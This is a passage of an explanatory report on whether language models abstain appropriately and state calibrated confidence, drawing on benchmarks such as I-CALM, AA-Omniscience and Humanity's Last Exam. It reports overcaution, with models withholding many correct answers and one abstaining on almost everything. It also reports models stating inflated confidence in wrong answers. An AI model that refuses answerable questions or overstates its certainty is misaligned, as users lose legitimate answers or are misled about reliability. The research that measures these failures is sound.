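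The proposal is for benchmarks, but a developer could put the same sentence in a system prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already includes a general principle of this kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* summarizes the principle as saying that it is "better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification" than to give confident information that may be wrong. The principle does not specify how sure a model has to be before it answers. A confidence target would settle that if models can estimate *p* and will act on the stated penalty.

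### Payoffs, confidence and principles in one prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a three-part prompt in *I-CALM*. The prompt asks the model for a confidence figure along with its answer, announces a payoff of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

The researchers compared I-CALM with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, using PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they made it give its best guess, which showed whether abstaining had prevented an error or withheld a right answer.

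The table shows outcomes per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's coverage and error rates. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No instruction | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | Plain instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No instruction | 56 | 44 | 0 |
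| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain instruction | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | No instruction | 31 | 66 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

The plain instruction removed many errors in all three models, but the share of right answers lost with them varied widely. Judging by the forced guesses, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its would-be errors and 53% of its right answers. Gemini withheld 47% and 16%, and Llama stopped answering almost entirely. With I-CALM, the results varied less across models, which withheld between 50% and 69% of would-be errors and between 12% and 20% of right answers.

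A developer could also skip the payoffs and principles, collect a confidence figure with every answer and discard the answers with the lowest figures. Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with this method, keeping the number of answers equal. They scored each method by the share of wrong answers it withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. They report that I-CALM scored 28.7% higher, which is the average of a 78% gain for the 2024 model Llama 3 8B, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

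An experiment with GPT-5 mini removed one part of the prompt at a time. With the full prompt, the model answered 56% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, with 43% wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68%, with 42% wrong. Without the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25%, with 26% wrong, so including that request more than doubled how often the model answered. A model may be less likely to withhold a doubtful answer when it can attach a low confidence figure, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is right, an uncertainty field could offset some of the overcaution that a stated-uncertainty prompt causes.

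The payoffs influenced GPT-5 mini, but it didn't respond in the way that would maximize its expected score. With the original payoffs, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is above 0.7. If a wrong answer loses 100 points instead of 1, that threshold rises to 0.994, and a model that applied the rule would abstain on nearly everything. GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of its would-be errors, compared with 48% under the original payoffs. When the reward for abstaining was instead raised to 40 points, abstaining was always the better choice, because a correct answer earned only 1 point, but the model still gave 68% of its right answers.

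Putting a confidence target such as "90%" in a system prompt is unlikely to produce answers that are right 90% of the time unless the model has been trained to respond to such targets.

### When the answer is missing from the document

The PopQA questions require a model to judge its own memory. Instructions seem to work better when the model can check whether a text contains the answer, although the evidence comes from a very small experiment. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 50 questions each. Ten came with a text that contained the answer. The correct response to the other 40 was to abstain, because the text was missing or irrelevant, because two sources contradicted each other, or because the prompt demanded a confident answer that nothing supported.

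Telling the models in a system prompt to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut hallucinations from 19 to 0 for GPT-4o mini, from 15 to 0 for GPT-4o and from 25 to 3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each lost a correct answer on one of the ten answerable questions. Ten questions are too few to estimate the true rate of such losses, which could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The mix of questions also favored abstaining. A program that always abstained would have scored 80%, higher than any of the three models scored without the instruction.

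When the sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o mini picked one side on all ten questions without the instruction and abstained on all ten with it. Hintsanen also tried a software filter that relied partly on agreement between samples, and it missed seven of the ten. The model had chosen the same side each time it was sampled, so its answers agreed. An instruction to look for conflicting evidence can therefore catch a kind of error that repeated sampling misses.

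Hintsanen's larger test asked 100 general questions without supplying any text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini obeyed the instruction every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed it 62 times. The test counted every answer as a hallucination, including true ones, so it measured obedience and not whether the models were wise to abstain.

### An option without an instruction

Developers sometimes give a model a way to abstain but no encouragement to use it. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice medical questions by adding an option to abstain and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the request to "make your best effort and select the correct answer".

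The table shows results per 100 questions from AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. The models answered directly, without examples or written reasoning.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45 → 34 | 55 → 29 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54 → 48 | 46 → 38 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 45 | 50 → 47 | 8 |
| Phi-4 | 55 → 55 | 45 → 43 | 1 |
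| GPT-4.1 | 76 → 74 | 24 → 26 | 0 |

Only Qwen2.5 7B abstained often, and it avoided 26 errors but lost 11 right answers. Qwen3 8B avoided 3 errors and lost 4 right answers, which is no better than skipping questions at random. The researchers recorded no abstentions from GPT-4.1 or the other three OpenAI models they tested, in any condition. Such a uniform result may partly reflect how they recorded the answers.

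They also deleted the most important clue from each question. Human annotators judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of the 49 altered questions they reviewed. Qwen models abstained on 5 of those 38. Turning on the models' reasoning mode made them abstain slightly less often, in line with results from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench.

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option to abstain makes abstention safer. Their figures support the weaker claim that the option helps a few models and that most need instructions on when to use it. Similarly, when Usman's open-weight models filled in forms, they hardly ever chose the empty option for the reaction they were describing.

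### Models that decline unprompted

Some models abstain often without being told to. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of people, places and things drawn at random from the database Wikidata. Each overview had to include three specified facts. Software then sorted the responses into abstentions, overviews that fit the subject, and hallucinations that didn't. The study did not rerun the models with a different prompt, so the effect of abstention can only be estimated by comparing models.

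In one comparison, the model that abstained more often hallucinated about half as much and gave just as many useful responses. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote a fitting overview for 38.8% of the subjects. Llama abstained on 31% and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma abstained on 3% and hallucinated on 59%.

Three models declined about half of all requests and lost more useful answers as a result. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49% and hallucinated on 7%. GPT-5 mini declined 50% and hallucinated on 4%, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1 mini declined almost none and hallucinated on 22%. But GPT-5 mini wrote fitting overviews for only 46% of subjects, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini. Per 100 requests, GPT-5 mini therefore produced 18 fewer hallucinations and 32 fewer fitting overviews. Not all 32 were real losses, because an overview can fit its subject and still get a date or a birthplace wrong.

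The third model, GPT-oss-20b, declined 56% of requests, and half of its remaining responses were hallucinations. A high abstention rate is no evidence that a model abstains on the right questions.

*Know2Guess* (2026) tested models on a mix of answerable questions and questions that call for abstention. Qwen3 8B abstained on all the questions that called for it, but also on 36% of the answerable ones. Mistral Small 3.2 abstained slightly less often when it should have (94%), but far less often on answerable questions (less than 4%).

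### How well do current models obey?

The best evidence on recent models comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the company Artificial Analysis. It contains 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells every model to answer only if it is confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong. The test therefore shows how models behave when given this instruction, but not how they would behave without it.

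The main score is 100 × (right − wrong)/total, with partly right answers and abstentions counting as zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions.

When the test appeared in November 2025, models mostly did not follow the instruction. Of 36 models, all but one attempted at least 65% of the questions. Only three got more right than wrong, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, one of the two highest figures, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

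Results have since improved a great deal, though unevenly. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. An article on the Italian site Money.it, *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, highlighted its hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. That rate covers only the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. This is still a lot, given that the model was instructed to answer only when confident and that OpenAI favors admitting uncertainty over confident error in its Model Spec.

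Money.it concluded that leading models were not improving and were only becoming surer of their mistakes. But The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* had already reported a record low hallucination rate of 22% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 in Artificial Analysis' test, against 20 for GPT-5.5. In October, Artificial Analysis launched a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which left out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, and its sibling Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%.

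The published scores and rates imply the following shares of all questions, give or take a point.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

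Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. In the Artificial Analysis ranking that GPT-6 Astra led, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. It presumably didn't know the answers to most of the questions and declined to answer nearly all of those.

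Every model on AA-Omniscience gets the same instruction to admit uncertainty, so differences in their results come from the models. Gemini 4 Carbon answers about one question in twenty incorrectly, while GPT-5 mostly did not follow the instruction. A developer might therefore reduce hallucination more by switching models than by rewording the prompt.

### Do the prompts only move a threshold?

A skeptic could say that none of these prompts makes a model better at telling its errors from its right answers, and that they only raise the level of confidence at which it will answer. The model would then make fewer errors because it answers fewer questions.

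Zong and colleagues' results for GPT-5 mini largely support this. The model's overall error rate, counting the forced guesses, changed little from prompt to prompt. As the prompts became stricter, the model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Would-be errors withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, with +100 for a right answer | 40% | 6% |
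| I-CALM without the principles | 48% | 10% |
| I-CALM | 64% | 19% |
| Payoffs, with +40 for abstaining | 78% | 32% |
| Plain "I don't know" instruction | 88% | 53% |

The trade-off steadily worsens as the model withholds more answers. Between the first row and I-CALM, it withholds about 1.8 percentage points more errors for each extra point of right answers withheld. Between the last two rows, it withholds only half a point more. A model whose judgment stayed fixed while its threshold for answering rose would produce this pattern, because it would withhold its most doubtful answers first.

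Zong and colleagues think the prompt does more than change the model's threshold for answering, because the gap between the two columns widens as they add parts to the prompt. They read this as better targeting. But the gap also widens when a model that answers nearly everything becomes moderately stricter, with no change in its judgment. In the table, the gap grows from 34 points to about 45 and then shrinks to 35. The comparison with an equal number of answers is a fairer test, and in it I-CALM clearly beat a simple confidence cutoff only on Llama 3 8B. On the two newer models, it gained a little in one case and lost a little in the other.

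Prompts to admit uncertainty can still be useful, even though the skeptic is mostly right about the mechanism, because a model's default threshold for answering is often wrong for the task. Without instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97 of every 100 questions and got 52 of them wrong. That suits a quiz in which a blank earns nothing, but not a service that answers questions about drug doses. Switching to I-CALM removed 32 errors and lost 9 right answers, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a third as much harm as a right answer does good. Switching from I-CALM to the plain instruction removed 14 more errors but lost 13 more right answers, so it is worthwhile only where errors are the bigger concern.

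A prompt is a clumsy way to set the threshold, though. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 70% and Llama almost none. Increasing the penalty for errors a hundredfold changed almost nothing. A confidence field with a cutoff gives finer control, because the developer can move the cutoff later without running the model again. But this requires software between the model and the reader. An ordinary chat has none, so the wording of the instruction may be the developer's only control.

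## Are the confidence figures that language models state calibrated?

Language models usually state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. The gap is widest on hard questions, partly because a model that gets nearly every easy question right can state 95% each time and be close to its actual accuracy. Even an inflated figure can help to catch errors if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In some leading models it is, but in small open-weight models the difference is often very small.

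### An early disagreement

Two 2023 studies seem to contradict each other. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked chat models for an answer and the probability that it was right. The stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' underlying probabilities for the same answers, which the researchers estimated by sampling. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that stated confidence was too high and clustered at round numbers, and that agreement among sampled answers was a better measure of confidence.

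*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes the early evidence as showing that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be more accurate than the underlying probabilities but remains too high when the prompt simply asks for a figure.

Tian and colleagues also tried more elaborate prompts, including one that asks for several candidate answers, each with a probability. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) kept to a single answer and a single figure because the simple version did about as well. But a single output doesn't show whether the model would confidently give a different answer if asked again. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, describe a case from Xiong and colleagues in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

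### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) provides a public record of the confidence that leading models state. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test, which now has 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and publishes a calibration error for most of them.

The system prompt requires a final answer and a confidence estimate from every model. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. The calibration error is a root-mean-square (RMS) error. Like ECE, it uses the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, but it is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. If half of a model's answers fall in a band with a gap of 10 points and half in a band with a gap of 50, the ECE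 is 30 and the RMS error is √((100 + 2500)/2), or about 36.

The table gives results for seven models as of May 2026. For comparison, the last column, which is not in the leaderboard, shows the error that a model with the same accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence every time. This is roughly 100 minus the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
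| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the seven, but its confidence figures were hardly better calibrated than a constant 100%. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did better by that comparison, though their errors of 38 and 47 points are still very large. Greater accuracy doesn't have to come with this much overconfidence. The leaderboard's second-ranked entry is 46.5% accurate, almost exactly the same as Gemini, but its calibration error is 20 points, the lowest on the list. The top entry is 54.8% accurate and has an error of 39 points.

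Calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if the stated confidence figures don't change. When HLE first appeared, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80. By autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was getting 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. A model with that accuracy could state 100% confidence in every answer and have a calibration error of only about 20.

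HLE also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary work. Its creators accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed it. Some reference answers are also wrong, and a model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question counts as overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organization, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Neither problem comes close to explaining an error of 51 points, but a developer shouldn't expect the same error on invoices or customer questions.

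### A few round numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common figures made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, which fits its result on HLE. Of those answers, 79% were right, hardly more than its overall accuracy of 78%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and 85% of the answers it marked 95 were right. The figures cluster even more in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that over 90% of the figures from chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) are near the maximum.

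Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, which is hard to reconcile with their other results for the model. If the figures above describe one pool of answers, about two-thirds of Gemini's errors carry the highest possible confidence, so its AUROC can't be above about 0.57. Averaging over three very different tests might explain the difference, but the claim that Gemini's stated confidence still ranks its answers well needs checking. GPT-5.2's AUROC of 0.88 does not conflict with its other figures in this way.

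Clustering affects what happens when a developer changes the cutoff that decides which values go to a human reviewer. Raising it from 0.96 to 0.99 may change nothing, because the model almost never states a figure in between, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 could send nearly half of the answers to review.

Dai and Wang then varied the scale. They measured how well the figures separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to what the model's accuracy would allow, with 1 meaning no information is lost. All seven models in this part of the study scored higher with a scale of 0 to 20 than with one of 0 to 100. The gains were modest, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A scale of 0 to 5 was too coarse. Changing the limits didn't remove the clustering. When the lowest permitted figure was 60, models still gave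 figures near the top, and with an odd range such as 0 to 73 they still tended to give round numbers.

Other comparisons don't yet establish a general rule. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which tested models that grade other models' work, a range of 0 to 100 gave better calibration than 0 to 1. *Calibration Is Not Enough* varied both the scale and the wording, for example by asking for a "probability" or a "confidence", and found that larger models gave more stable figures across prompts. A developer can easily try a scale of 0 to 20, but has to measure calibration again after changing the scale.

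Asking a model for a confidence number may also work less well than letting it say "I don't know". In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. The information doesn't settle the question. When the model could answer "I don't know", it still gave a definite answer to 27% of such puzzles. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 for 80% of them. Allowing hedging words such as "might" gave the best result, with 14% answered as certain. The comparison isn't quite even, because the numeric prompt asked for a rating without having the model write an answer first, and the scoring treated only a 5 as certain.

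### Is stated confidence better than token confidence?

The early studies compared stated confidence with signals computed from the model's probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that which performs better can depend on an easily overlooked detail.

Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, which makes 20 combinations. A single prompt asked each model for both a guess and a probability. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token confidence. In one version that text was the bare question, and in another it was the full prompt that had produced the answer.

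| Score, averaged over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the full prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token confidence after the bare question but a lower one after the full prompt. Although the answers stayed the same, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations under AUROC and in 8 under ECE, counting only changes too large to plausibly be noise.

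Token confidence had nearly the same ECE in both versions, but its average rose sharply. It was 0.149 after the bare question, usually well below accuracy, and 0.732 after the full prompt, above accuracy in all 20 combinations. Which version is better calibrated therefore depends mainly on how hard the questions are, because low scores look well calibrated when a model gets most questions wrong and high scores do when it gets most of them right.

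Suppose the question is who wrote *Emma* and the model's answer is "Jane Austen". If the prompt contains only the question, a chat model is likely to begin with a full sentence, so "Jane" has a low probability as the first word even if the model would name no other author, whereas "Jane" is the natural first word if the prompt asks only for a guess. This effect of the prompt is probably the main reason for the shift, because Kim and Kang found that most of the shift appeared as soon as they added an instruction to give only a short answer. With that instruction, token confidence already had a slightly better AUROC than stated confidence, and adding the request for a probability increased the difference only a little.

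The grading method also affects the comparison. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, the difference in ECE between the two signals changed by an average of 0.181 with the bare question as context, but by only 0.005 with the full prompt. The choice of context mattered less for multiple-choice questions, where the instruction to answer with a single letter leaves less room for different phrasings. On those questions, changing the context never changed which signal had the better AUROC.

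A running system would use token confidence computed after the prompt that produced the answer, so that version is the relevant one for a developer. It did better than stated confidence on both measures in these small models. The effect of context also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering.

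These results make older rankings hard to use. Kim and Kang note that some earlier studies measured token probabilities after a prompt that asked for confidence, others after one that didn't, and some don't specify the context. Two studies could therefore produce opposite rankings without either making an error.

### Does the figure depend on the answer?

An uncertainty field is supposed to contain the chance that a particular answer is right, so the figure should fall if a developer replaces the model's answer with a wrong one.

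Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the output themselves and had the model add only the probability. On average, the probability was just 5.6 percentage points higher for the reference answer than for a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The reference answer got the higher probability in about a third of pairs and the wrong answer in 22%. In the other 46%, the two probabilities were identical.

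The spelling of an answer affected the models' confidence more than whether the answer was correct. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, the models gave the standard form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were right. When a model had got a question wrong, it also gave its own answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the right one.

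Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) found the same weakness by a different method in *ADVICE*. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B up to 30 different answers to each question and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible confidence labels. For many pairs of answers, the probabilities were nearly the same. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, the models whose results they show still reported high confidence.

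The figures were high as well as nearly equal. Nearly equal figures would be reasonable if a model had no idea of the answer, but they should then all be low. The stated figures were also of little use for finding errors. Across three models and three sets of questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.56. Instructing the models to consider their own answer raised it to 0.60 at best.

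Seo and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, rewarding a difference in confidence. Training on one to two thousand questions was enough to raise AUROC on trivia to 0.75–0.77, and confidence now fell when padding replaced the answer. This supports their explanation that the models' confidence had not depended on the answer. On logic questions, which the training didn't include, AUROC reached only 0.58–0.59, so making confidence depend on the answer isn't enough when a model is poor at judging whether the answer is right.

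Models also state high confidence in incompatible claims. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model states 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90% confidence that he was born in 1990. The probabilities of two birth years can't add up to more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility, a readiness to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt.

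Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. A developer could therefore try sending an extracted value back in a new conversation, as if a user had written it. Lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, so the developer would need to test this on answers already known to be right or wrong.

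Other evidence suggests that models do take the answer into account. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Activations just after the answer explained about 75% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 20% for activations just before it. They conclude that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

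Kim and Kang's data suggest how these findings could fit together. When they supplied an answer taken from a different question, confidence dropped to 18% on average. A model may give a low figure to "Mount Everest" as the author of *Emma* but almost the same figure to "Charlotte Brontë" as to "Jane Austen". Asking for a confidence figure would then catch absurd answers but could miss hallucinations, which are usually plausible.

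### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that stated confidence is poor because better information in the model's activations doesn't reach the output, rather than because the model lacks that information.

One study covered three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the share of right answers was used as its true accuracy on that question. The researchers then trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) to predict this accuracy from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

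Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Between the accuracy and confidence probes, it stayed below 0.04. This result alone proves little, because even two random directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence, and compared the two groups. The average angle between them was 76° to 80°, compared with 79° for random groups, so the information about accuracy hardly overlapped with the information behind the stated confidence.

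Miao and Ungar also report that asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence at once worsens calibration. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also asked for a solution, they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination".

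The name is broader than what the experiment tested. The combined prompt told the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The result therefore concerns a model that is about to do both tasks. It is consistent with the evidence from Kale and from Finlay and colleagues that a confidence figure is usually more informative when given after the answer, and it gives developers another reason not to ask for confidence before the solution in the same output.

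Miao and Ungar added the confidence direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was rating its confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this moved the average stated confidence on math problems from 18% with strong subtraction to 86% with strong addition. They then chose the adjustment for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's prediction. ECE on math problems fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B.

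This is good evidence that the activations contain usable information that the stated confidence leaves out. The method is less useful in practice because it needs access to activations, which developers don't have for closed models, and the reported figures come from averaging 50 ratings per question. The probe also works before the model answers, so it can't identify which of two conflicting answers is wrong.

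Other studies of model internals also find a bias toward high confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence figures to a small group of components in each model, which stayed largely the same across datasets. These components responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was right. Adjusting only the top ten improved calibration considerably.

Mazzaccara and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B expresses certainty by default and that a small set of internal features overrides this default when the text calls for doubt. Strengthening 20 of those features changed 30 of 82 unjustified answers to "I don't know". The same change corrected only 1 of 241 unjustified confidence ratings, because the model already gave the top rating a probability of about 95%. None of this work on internals tested the leading closed models, so it can't explain why, for example,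 GPT-5.4 Pro is better calibrated on HLE than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Before trusting a figure on a new task

To test calibration on their own task, developers need a random sample of answers known to be right or wrong. The test should use the same model, prompt, confidence scale and grading rule as the finished system. If the model will rate answers from another source, such as a different model or an older database, the sample has to come from that source. Kim and Kang found that a confidence cutoff set on a model's own answers doesn't carry over to answers supplied to it.

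Because models use so few figures, the most useful summary is a table of accuracy for each one. Suppose a developer labels 300 answers from an assistant that answers questions about company policy (the numbers are invented):

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 102 | 85% |
| 95% | 120 | 96 | 80% |
| 80% | 60 | 30 | 50% |

The ECE is 0.18, and every confidence figure is too high. At the earlier cutoff of 0.95, which assumes that a review costs $1 and an undetected error costs $20, 240 answers would skip review based on the model's stated confidence. Their 42 errors would cost $840, while reviewing all 240 would cost $240. The sample is large enough to show that the top group's accuracy is below the cutoff, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 90%.

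The figures still contain some information. Their AUROC is 0.66, and a reviewer with time to check only 60 answers would find 30 errors in the lowest-confidence group, compared with about 14 in a random sample. The developer can also replace 100%, 95% and 80% with the measured accuracies of 85%, 80% and 50%, then check the new figures on a fresh sample.

A developer needs a new table for each new task, even with the same model. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tested how much stated confidence added to a signal computed from a model's reasoning. For Claude, adding the stated figure raised AUROC by 0.112 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but by only 0.006 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude's repeated ratings of the same question also varied about six times as much on GPQA. A developer can check for this instability before paying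 anyone to grade answers, by having the model rate the same answers several times. But stable ratings aren't necessarily accurate, since a model could state 95% every time, whether or not its answers were right.

Kim and Kang's supplied-answer test is also worth repeating. The developer takes some questions with known answers, supplies a plausible wrong answer to each, such as the notice period for a different type of contract, and compares the model's ratings of the wrong answers with its ratings of the right ones. If the ratings barely differ, the field will not catch errors that a human reader is also likely to miss.

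## Does reasoning before answering make stated confidence more reliable?

Reasoning before answering usually makes stated confidence more accurate when the question has an answer and the prompt asks for a confidence figure. But reasoning models have done worse than ordinary ones at noticing that a question has no answer. A developer who switches to a reasoning model could therefore get more accurate confidence figures from a model that less often declines to answer when it should.

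### Better figures on answerable questions

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model solved a question, assessed how sure it was, and then chose one of ten labeled bands, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Some reasoning models tended to skip the assessment, so the researchers inserted an opening sentence to prompt it.

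Reasoning models get more answers right, which can lower ECE even if their confidence doesn't change. Yoon and colleagues therefore included two sets of factual questions on which long reasoning hardly affects accuracy. On the easier set, TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen got 72.7% right and the ordinary Qwen2.5 got 71.8%, but the reasoning model's ECE was much lower (0.042 against 0.129). On the harder set, NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but still had a better ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

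Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is slightly too high, because two of the six models have identical results on all six sets of questions, which looks like a copying error, and because it leaves out one small rise in ECE. If we exclude those two models and include the rise, reasoning still does better on every measure in 20 of 24 comparisons.

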